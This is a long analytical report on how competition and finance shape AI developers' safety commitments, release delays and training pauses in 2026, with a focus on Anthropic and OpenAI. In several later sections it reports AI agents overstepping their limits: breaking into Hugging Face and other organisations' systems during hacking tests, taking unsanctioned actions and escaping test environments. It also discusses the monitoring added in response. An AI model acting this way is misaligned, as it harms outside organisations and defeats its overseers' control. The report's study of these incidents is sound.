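The delay would nearly double the quarter's operating loss but barely reduce the company's cash. Anthropic received roughly $79 billion from the share sale and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to a group of technology companies. These proceeds and the cash it held in September total more than three times what it must pay its suppliers over the next year.

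Sharma, who advises on international AI standards, recommends that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before approving any launch. Such a delay would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion under the same 10% assumption. It would cost $5 billion if Anthropic lost 30% of sales for those 90 days, and $6.7 billion if 10% of its business left and stayed away for a year. Even $6.7 billion is only about 5% of the cash it held in September.

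Some industrial customers would probably reduce the cost of a delay, because a plant that prefers to keep a version it has already tested would keep paying for it while the next one is delayed. But a manufacturer choosing a supplier for its first AI agent might not wait, and Anthropic could lose the account for years.

Releasing a model too early can also cost money. Anthropic warns that it may discover a model's abilities only after release, and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). If an accident would cost Anthropic $10 billion, a month of testing that cost $550 million would pay for itself by removing a 5.5% chance of that accident, even without counting harm to other people.

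### Investors' expectations

Since Anthropic could pay for a delay from its cash, investors' expectations probably matter more than the cost of the delay. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to employees. A 1% fall in the share price would remove $15 billion, or 27 times the sales lost in the illustration. Anthropic wouldn't lose cash if its share price fell, but it would raise less the next time it sold shares.

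Employees have a more personal stake. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Bad news about a launch in early 2027 would therefore be expensive for some of the people who help judge whether a model is ready.

The pressure also grows with time. About $826 billion of the commitments fall due after the first 12 months. Spread evenly over nine years, that would be $92 billion a year, compared with the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in the third quarter. Some of the contracts end much earlier, so payments will probably be uneven. AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50* predicts that the company will run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more.

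Anthropic therefore needs to grow just to pay for computing it has already ordered, and it grows mainly by releasing new models. One late model would hardly affect that growth, but always testing for three months longer than OpenAI might. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, similarly objected in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wants investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety may not keep up.

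### Who could order a delay at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore accept a loss for safety. But the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, so they could also defend a hasty release as a way of balancing them.

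In practice, management makes the first decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Otherwise Amodei, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, has a large say in whether to delay a model and miss a sales target.

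The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects four of the seven directors and can generally remove them, but it can't itself dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them, which is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

The seven founders control, by majority vote among themselves, a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes it as unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety.

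Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they can't force Anthropic to release a model early, and they have little power to make it delay one. According to Sharma, outside investors can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. Someone who bought that many shares on the first day of trading couldn't bring a case before November 2027, by which time the model in dispute would probably be out of date.

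Anthropic can point to choices that cost it money. In a reply to the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed strict filters on biological questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. Anthropic also argues that it must build more powerful AI to make AI safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* This may be true, but the argument also gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its investors already want.

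Mowshowitz doubts that the trust has the right expertise, calling it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*). Neither is an AI researcher, although Narasimhan's job has taught him what it is like to hold back a product for more trials.

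### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's history suggests that a board can't rely on its formal powers. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that it had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable shares, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A board that tried to stop a particular release might meet the same opposition, though OpenAI's board hadn't tried to do that. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing its trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a similar crisis could happen at Anthropic.

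OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general published at the time, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On paper, these terms are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. But when the new structure began, the two boards had mostly the same members, which limited the Foundation's independence from the business.

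OpenAI also depends more on investors' goodwill. If a 30-day delay cost it 10% of sales, it would lose about $330 million, far less than its operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It needs outside money to cover losses that large. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, but AP reports that it doesn't plan to go public until 2027. Delaying a model in the months before a listing could lower the price investors will pay for its shares.

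Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can pay for AI research even if a model is late. Neither has an outside body with power over its board, like the trust or the Foundation, and the founders of both companies have long held a majority of the votes. The founders could therefore ignore shareholders who want either a faster release or more caution. The Straits Times recounts that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised such issues.

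Google profits when some customers choose Claude. It holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Anthropic has agreed to pay it $114.5 billion for computing. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, these ties lower Google's enmity towards Anthropic, which should make Google less willing to cut corners to win. They don't protect Google against OpenAI, though, and Google's income also lets it race for longer than either company.

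## Has rivalry changed the written safety commitments?

Rivalry has changed the written safety commitments, and the developers mostly admit it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published safety frameworks that let them do less if their rivals do less. Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026, when it gave up a promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short and made its promises of delay depend on what its competitors do. The frameworks cover the whole market, so they are evidence about competition in general, not about competition for industrial customers.

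### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was based on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards against misuse and theft that become stricter as models become more capable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

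The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, went further. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Anthropic therefore made its old policy sound stricter than it was when it wrote in 2026 that the policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

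Anthropic also loosened some requirements for reasons unrelated to rivals. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time to improve their tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025, the same month it began applying ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

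Anthropic justified the last change by arguing that attackers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. That may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic was also adjusting the standard to what it could meet. A developer can weaken a safety commitment simply because it is hard to keep, so it is difficult to attribute every change to rivalry.

### What replaced the promise

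Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

For some dangers, the two lists are similar. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters on what the model will answer. This promise does not depend on what competitors do, though competition could lead Anthropic to rewrite the policy again.

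The lists differ more for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the results. These steps are useful, but Anthropic could complete all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

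Appendix A of the policy sets out when competitors' behaviour obliges Anthropic to delay. The duty applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. It wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
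| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Yes, until its protections match theirs |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
| A close rival lacks strong safety measures | No |

The bottom row covers any situation that Appendix A doesn't list, which is the usual situation in a race. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build a highly capable model, and only two of the rivals can show that theirs is safe. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, so Appendix A doesn't require it to wait.

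In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's safety level falls as its lead shrinks. Similarly, Anthropic's duty to delay ends when it loses its lead. The main difference is that Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections as a minimum, whereas a developer in the model can drop every precaution.

If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and defends going ahead with a release partly by pointing out that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish what it knows about those rivals' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These requirements make the decision slower and more visible, but they don't prohibit the release.

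The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so little in it applies directly to a factory. A burst pressure vessel, for example, wouldn't cross any of its thresholds. The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, and the Hitachi agreement would presumably qualify. But the officer would be checking for dangers such as biological weapons and sabotage by AI, not for whether a turbine is safe.

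### How the policy changed after February

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The changelog lists four revisions since the February rewrite, and none of the explanations cites a rival.

Some of the revisions strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, the document in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. The trust must also approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in the public version. But the July revision also narrowed guaranteed access to the full text within the company, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to circulate more widely in a company of its size.

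Anthropic also clarified in April that it remains free to pause in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover, and it states in the current text that it "would strongly consider" doing so. A company is always free to pause, so this wording adds a statement of intention but doesn't require Anthropic to pause.

The changes to the thresholds could matter more, because the thresholds determine when any duty begins. In February, a model met the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic changed the threshold to a model that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists and so lead to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires less damage but seems to require a more capable model, since a model can significantly help a team without being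 able to replace such a specialist.

This change took effect on 26 May, and Anthropic made its powerful Mythos-class models generally available in June. Anthropic probably gained little commercially from moving the threshold, despite the suspicious timing, because crossing it wouldn't have obliged the company to withhold a model. Under its own plan, Anthropic would instead have had to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and share its findings with policymakers.

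The threshold for automated AI research has also changed. In February, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic has since added a second test, whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In July it specified that a model doesn't meet the first test if help from AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed by half. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress arguably isn't. Still, the duty to delay in Appendix A depends on this threshold, so that duty could begin later under the July wording.

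### Anthropic's reasons, and the case against them

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic argues more fully in the policy that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

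Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a post that accompanied the rewrite:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. The tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they had put competitiveness and growth first.
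- **Safeguards that one company can't build.** The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers. It considers this level "currently not possible", and likely to require help from national security agencies.

The third argument is the strongest. If nobody can build a safeguard yet, promising to pause until it exists means promising to stop for years, and a company that expected to break that promise would do better to withdraw it openly. But this argument applies only to the highest levels of security. It doesn't explain why Anthropic should drop the promise to pause when it could build a safeguard in six months and a rival was close behind.

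Anthropic also concedes that no developer had yet paused while careless rivals moved ahead. It changed the policy because it thought this was likely to happen, not because a particular competitor had forced it to.

A more basic difficulty is that every developer can use the same argument. If five developers each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%. If one withdraws, the risk falls to about 7.8%, so each developer can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without it. If all five reason this way, nobody withdraws. Anthropic partly addresses this in its disclosure rules, where it promises to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk rivals have already created.

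In an exchange with Amodei that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI-policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the rewrite among the ways Anthropic has fallen short of its image. He objects that the company abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also criticises the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic uses to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53. Calvin says it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defends both documents as necessary for flexibility.

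It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise than to say that it broke it. Anthropic had always described the policy as one it would revise, and it says it made the change before reaching the levels where the old requirements would have been hardest to meet. But the people who relied on the promise have lost much the same thing as if it had been broken, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping becomes expensive.

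That time may have been close. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The company added that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

Amodei's broader defence is what he calls the "race to the top", in which a responsible developer sets an example that leads its competitors to improve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from recruitment. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect, but gives no example. He says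 the mechanism works best for the company in the lead, though leading also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so he doesn't think better standards elsewhere make up for faster progress. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. This seems only partly right to me. It weakens the case for staying ahead no matter what, but few rivals would presumably watch a company that fell far behind.

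### Competitor clauses at other developers

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its requirements for a type of danger if another developer builds or releases a model that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

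OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because Anthropic doesn't promise to remain safer than a careless competitor. But OpenAI's minimum then depends on how weak the worst rival's safeguards are. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 65% and still be more protective than the rival. The only remaining check would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk, and a rival's dangerous model makes it easier to judge that another would add little risk.

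Google DeepMind's clause is broader and vaguer. Its February 2025 framework describes some protections as recommendations for the industry, because they do society little good unless every developer adopts them. Whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others do. Anthropic gave similar reasoning a year later.

Meta's framework, also from February 2025, has a similar effect. Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and Meta can't reduce the risk. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, so the promise wouldn't apply.

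| Developer and version | Trigger | Permitted relaxation | Required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A close rival lacks strong safety measures | No duty to delay a highly capable model | Comparison with rivals, expected benefits and lobbying for regulation, if it relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards | Weaker safeguards for that danger, but stronger than the rival's | Public acknowledgement, with supporting information |
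| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May not adopt some recommended protections | None specified in the clause |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other tools already enable the same harm | The model may fall below the threshold for stopping development | None specified in the definition |

The framework SpaceXAI published in August 2025, when it was still called xAI, set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects. These limits don't change when a rival releases a less safe model, although the company can change them itself. The French developer Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most capable models must write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office.

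### Revisions after the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, OpenAI announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said that much of the text dated from 2023 and that its models were now approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. The company said the breach was not the only reason for the rewrite.

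OpenAI announced stricter practices alongside the rewrite. It extended monitoring across the development process and began adding security safeguards earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%. At that rate, OpenAI would need 120 chips to do the work that a rival without the monitoring could do with 100. OpenAI accepted this extra computing while competing closely with Anthropic, which is hard to explain if rivalry only makes developers careless.

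In November OpenAI published an account of how it manages risk from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. This stricter monitoring doesn't determine whether OpenAI will keep, narrow or drop the competitor clause when it replaces the framework.

Anthropic's changes after the summer are mostly outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. One concerns its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on and doesn't treat as hard commitments. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed this goal in October, almost three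 months early. This is mildly reassuring, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

On 30 November, Amodei announced steps that bind Anthropic more directly. They include a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic has also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Amodei calls these actions voluntary and unilateral, although Anthropic had said nine months earlier that it couldn't commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone. He hopes to formalise the steps over time, but for now Anthropic can reverse them without rewriting the policy.

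### What the wording and the dates show about motive

The texts show that developers considered their rivals when they wrote these promises, and that some obligations now depend on what those rivals do, but they don't prove that any developer wanted to protect its sales. A company that cared only about preventing catastrophe might write much the same clause because it thought pausing alone would do more harm than good.

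Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes its goals partly to make sure this work gets done. This shows that the conflict exists inside the company, but not that the conflict determined the wording of Appendix A.

The industrial agreements are unlikely to have caused these changes, given the dates. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published their clauses in early 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic announced its partnerships with Hitachi and SAP in May 2026, and ADNOC signed with OpenAI in November. The hope of winning such customers could still have influenced the changes, but none of the texts mentions it.

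Anthropic was also not falling behind when it withdrew the pledge. According to Amodei, it already had Mythos-class models in February and gave up much of its several-month lead by not making them generally available until June. Under the simple race argument, a developer with a large lead should become more careful. Anthropic loosened its written promise and held back its strongest model at about the same time, so a policy's text can be a poor guide to what a developer does next.

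Both Anthropic and OpenAI also rewrote their frameworks as their models neared the thresholds. At that point, a developer has to apply a threshold for the first time and can discover that it is badly drawn. The threshold also begins to cost the developer money. Either reason could explain the rewrites without a rival, although a close rival raises the cost.

### When a commitment costs a customer

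The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to relax its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute led to President Trump's order against Anthropic's technology in late February 2026. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can keep defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. It accepted the phrase about all lawful purposes but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how well existing law and OpenAI's technical controls would enforce those limits. OpenAI gained from Anthropic's refusal, but it is disputed whether it did so by accepting weaker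 limits.

Anthropic took this stand in the same week that it withdrew its pledge to pause. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because the limits on military use weren't in the Responsible Scaling Policy. They restricted what a customer could do with a model that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic was willing to lose a customer over them, but not to promise to stop developing models while its rivals continued. It may have thought that it could survive losing one customer but could never regain its place at the frontier. Even so, Amodei later wrote that the company's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future."

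A military buyer has powers that an industrial one lacks. An oil company that dislikes a restriction can buy elsewhere, but it can't tell every government agency to do the same or pressure the developer's other customers. The two markets overlap, however. A shipbuilder such as Huntington Ingalls, which sells warships to the US Navy, would have reason to avoid a supplier with this designation even if it did not object to the supplier's limits.

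Anthropic's strict filters on biological questions are a closer parallel to an ordinary commercial dispute. They block some legitimate research, and Amodei says competitors sometimes win over biologists by advertising more permissive models. He offers no figures for the lost sales, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. But competitors could win over a chemical company in the same way if a model kept blocking its engineers' questions.

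## What have developers done when a model looked unsafe to release?

Developers have delayed, paused and cancelled models for safety reasons, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so repeatedly in 2026 while competing for the same business customers. They usually held back a finished model before it had hurt anyone, but they paused training only after their agents had accessed computers without permission. The developers didn't mention industrial customers when explaining these decisions, so the decisions are evidence about competition in general.

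### Short tests, late documents and one delay in 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, when it had once given them months. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources familiar with the tests and linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. Few other reports connect competition to shorter testing so directly.

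Developers have also released models before publishing safety documentation, or without publishing it. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, the equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. A developer that publishes a card late may have run its safety tests before release, but outsiders can't check them until the card appears, and by then customers may have built the model into their work.

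OpenAI also delayed a release in July 2025. The model was one that anyone could download, so OpenAI couldn't take it back if it found a fault after release. Altman had already postponed it by a month, and he now postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Earlier that day, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, a free model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests. OpenAI still waited until August, though the delay cost it relatively little revenue because a free download earns no fees.

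### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared in June 2026

Anthropic gave up more when it held back Mythos. In early April 2026, according to Gizmodo, it said it wouldn't release the model publicly because of its hacking abilities. There had been no public report of harm at that point. At about the same time, Anthropic began moving staff to security work, including around 150 product engineers. Mythos-class models reached general users only in June. By then, according to Amodei, Anthropic had lost much of its lead.

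Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, by contrast, to comply with a government order. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed* (2026), the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

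Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the order came, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic decided how to comply, but it didn't decide to stop selling, so those 19 days aren't evidence of voluntary caution.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It couldn't take full advantage of Fable 5's absence, because the Trump administration had asked it to stagger the rollout. Fortune (2026) reports that customers needed US government clearance to use Sol. So OpenAI's restraint that month also began with a government request.

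An order based on nationality is a particular problem for customers such as Japan-based Hitachi. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so a factory that had kept an older version, as change control encourages, could have continued working.

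### What the agents did, and how long disclosure took

Developers test hacking ability by having a model attack practice systems, which are supposed to be sealed off from the internet. In 2026, some agents in these tests reached real systems.

The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named. OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that was running with reduced safeguards and is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, but it bases this on tests it ran itself afterward.

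Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing on 30 July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute separately recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Meta also reported that a model had escaped its test environment.

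In less hostile settings, some other OpenAI agents exceeded their instructions while collecting data from US government websites, as The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* recounts. Another OpenAI model got into an Australian public health portal. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

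| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's model enters an Australian health portal | June | By late September |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's research model reaches the internet | 20 September | Within a week, from OpenAI |

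Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, disclosed it four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. Slow disclosure can therefore reflect slow detection rather than concealment. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for taking too long to report the health portal incident, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*.

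Because of these delays, customers can choose a supplier without knowing about its incidents. SAP and Hitachi announced their agreements with Anthropic in May, after the first of its incidents but more than two months before the public heard of them. Unless Anthropic already knew and told the two companies privately, they couldn't have taken the incidents into account.

Tests before release didn't reveal the problem either. Anthropic admitted in a later assessment that its audits had given no warning of behaviour so far from what its developers intended. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including an exercise that can't be solved legitimately, to see whether the model oversteps its limits to solve it. A developer can delay a model only when something about it looks dangerous, so a careful release policy gives little protection against a fault that the tests miss.

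### The first pauses in training

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service used for training the same day, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The company says that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure for either.

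In the same post, OpenAI admits that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and hadn't watched every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI later described the pause as keeping its promise to slow or stop development when it couldn't make a system safe enough. It deserves credit for slowing down, which took a real sacrifice. But it had kept training until outsiders were harmed, so the pause isn't evidence that it would have stopped after only a warning.

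Anthropic's pauses followed the same pattern. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after its July disclosures, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. Anthropic also halted the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring.

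Reports differ on whether the outside tests had restarted. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says that Anthropic was lifting the pause, but Gizmodo found no restart date in the company's post. Pausing outside tests protects third parties from runaway tests, but it also removes an independent safeguard unless the developer holds back new models until the testers return.

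Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped selling the models it had already released. They also slowed down at about the same time, each because of its own incidents, so neither fell as far behind as it would have by slowing down alone. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a runner-up doesn't catch up with the leader if both slow down by the same amount. These weeks are therefore little evidence of what either company would do if its rival kept going at full speed.

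### How GPT-6 Astra reached the market

OpenAI had a separate reason to delay GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's earlier models had reached only High.

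Astra was also a valuable product. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, explains that it can use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so customers don't need to build a connection to each one. This could be especially useful to a manufacturer with old software that can't be connected any other way.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and said its safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release. Two days later it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to business and enterprise customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for vetted testers. The release came 27 days after the warning, though OpenAI would probably have needed some of that time anyway to finish the product.

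OpenAI published evidence that it had used the time well. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent and no other safeguard intervened, an attacker who tried ten times with Astra would still have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI does have other safeguards, including filters outside the model and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

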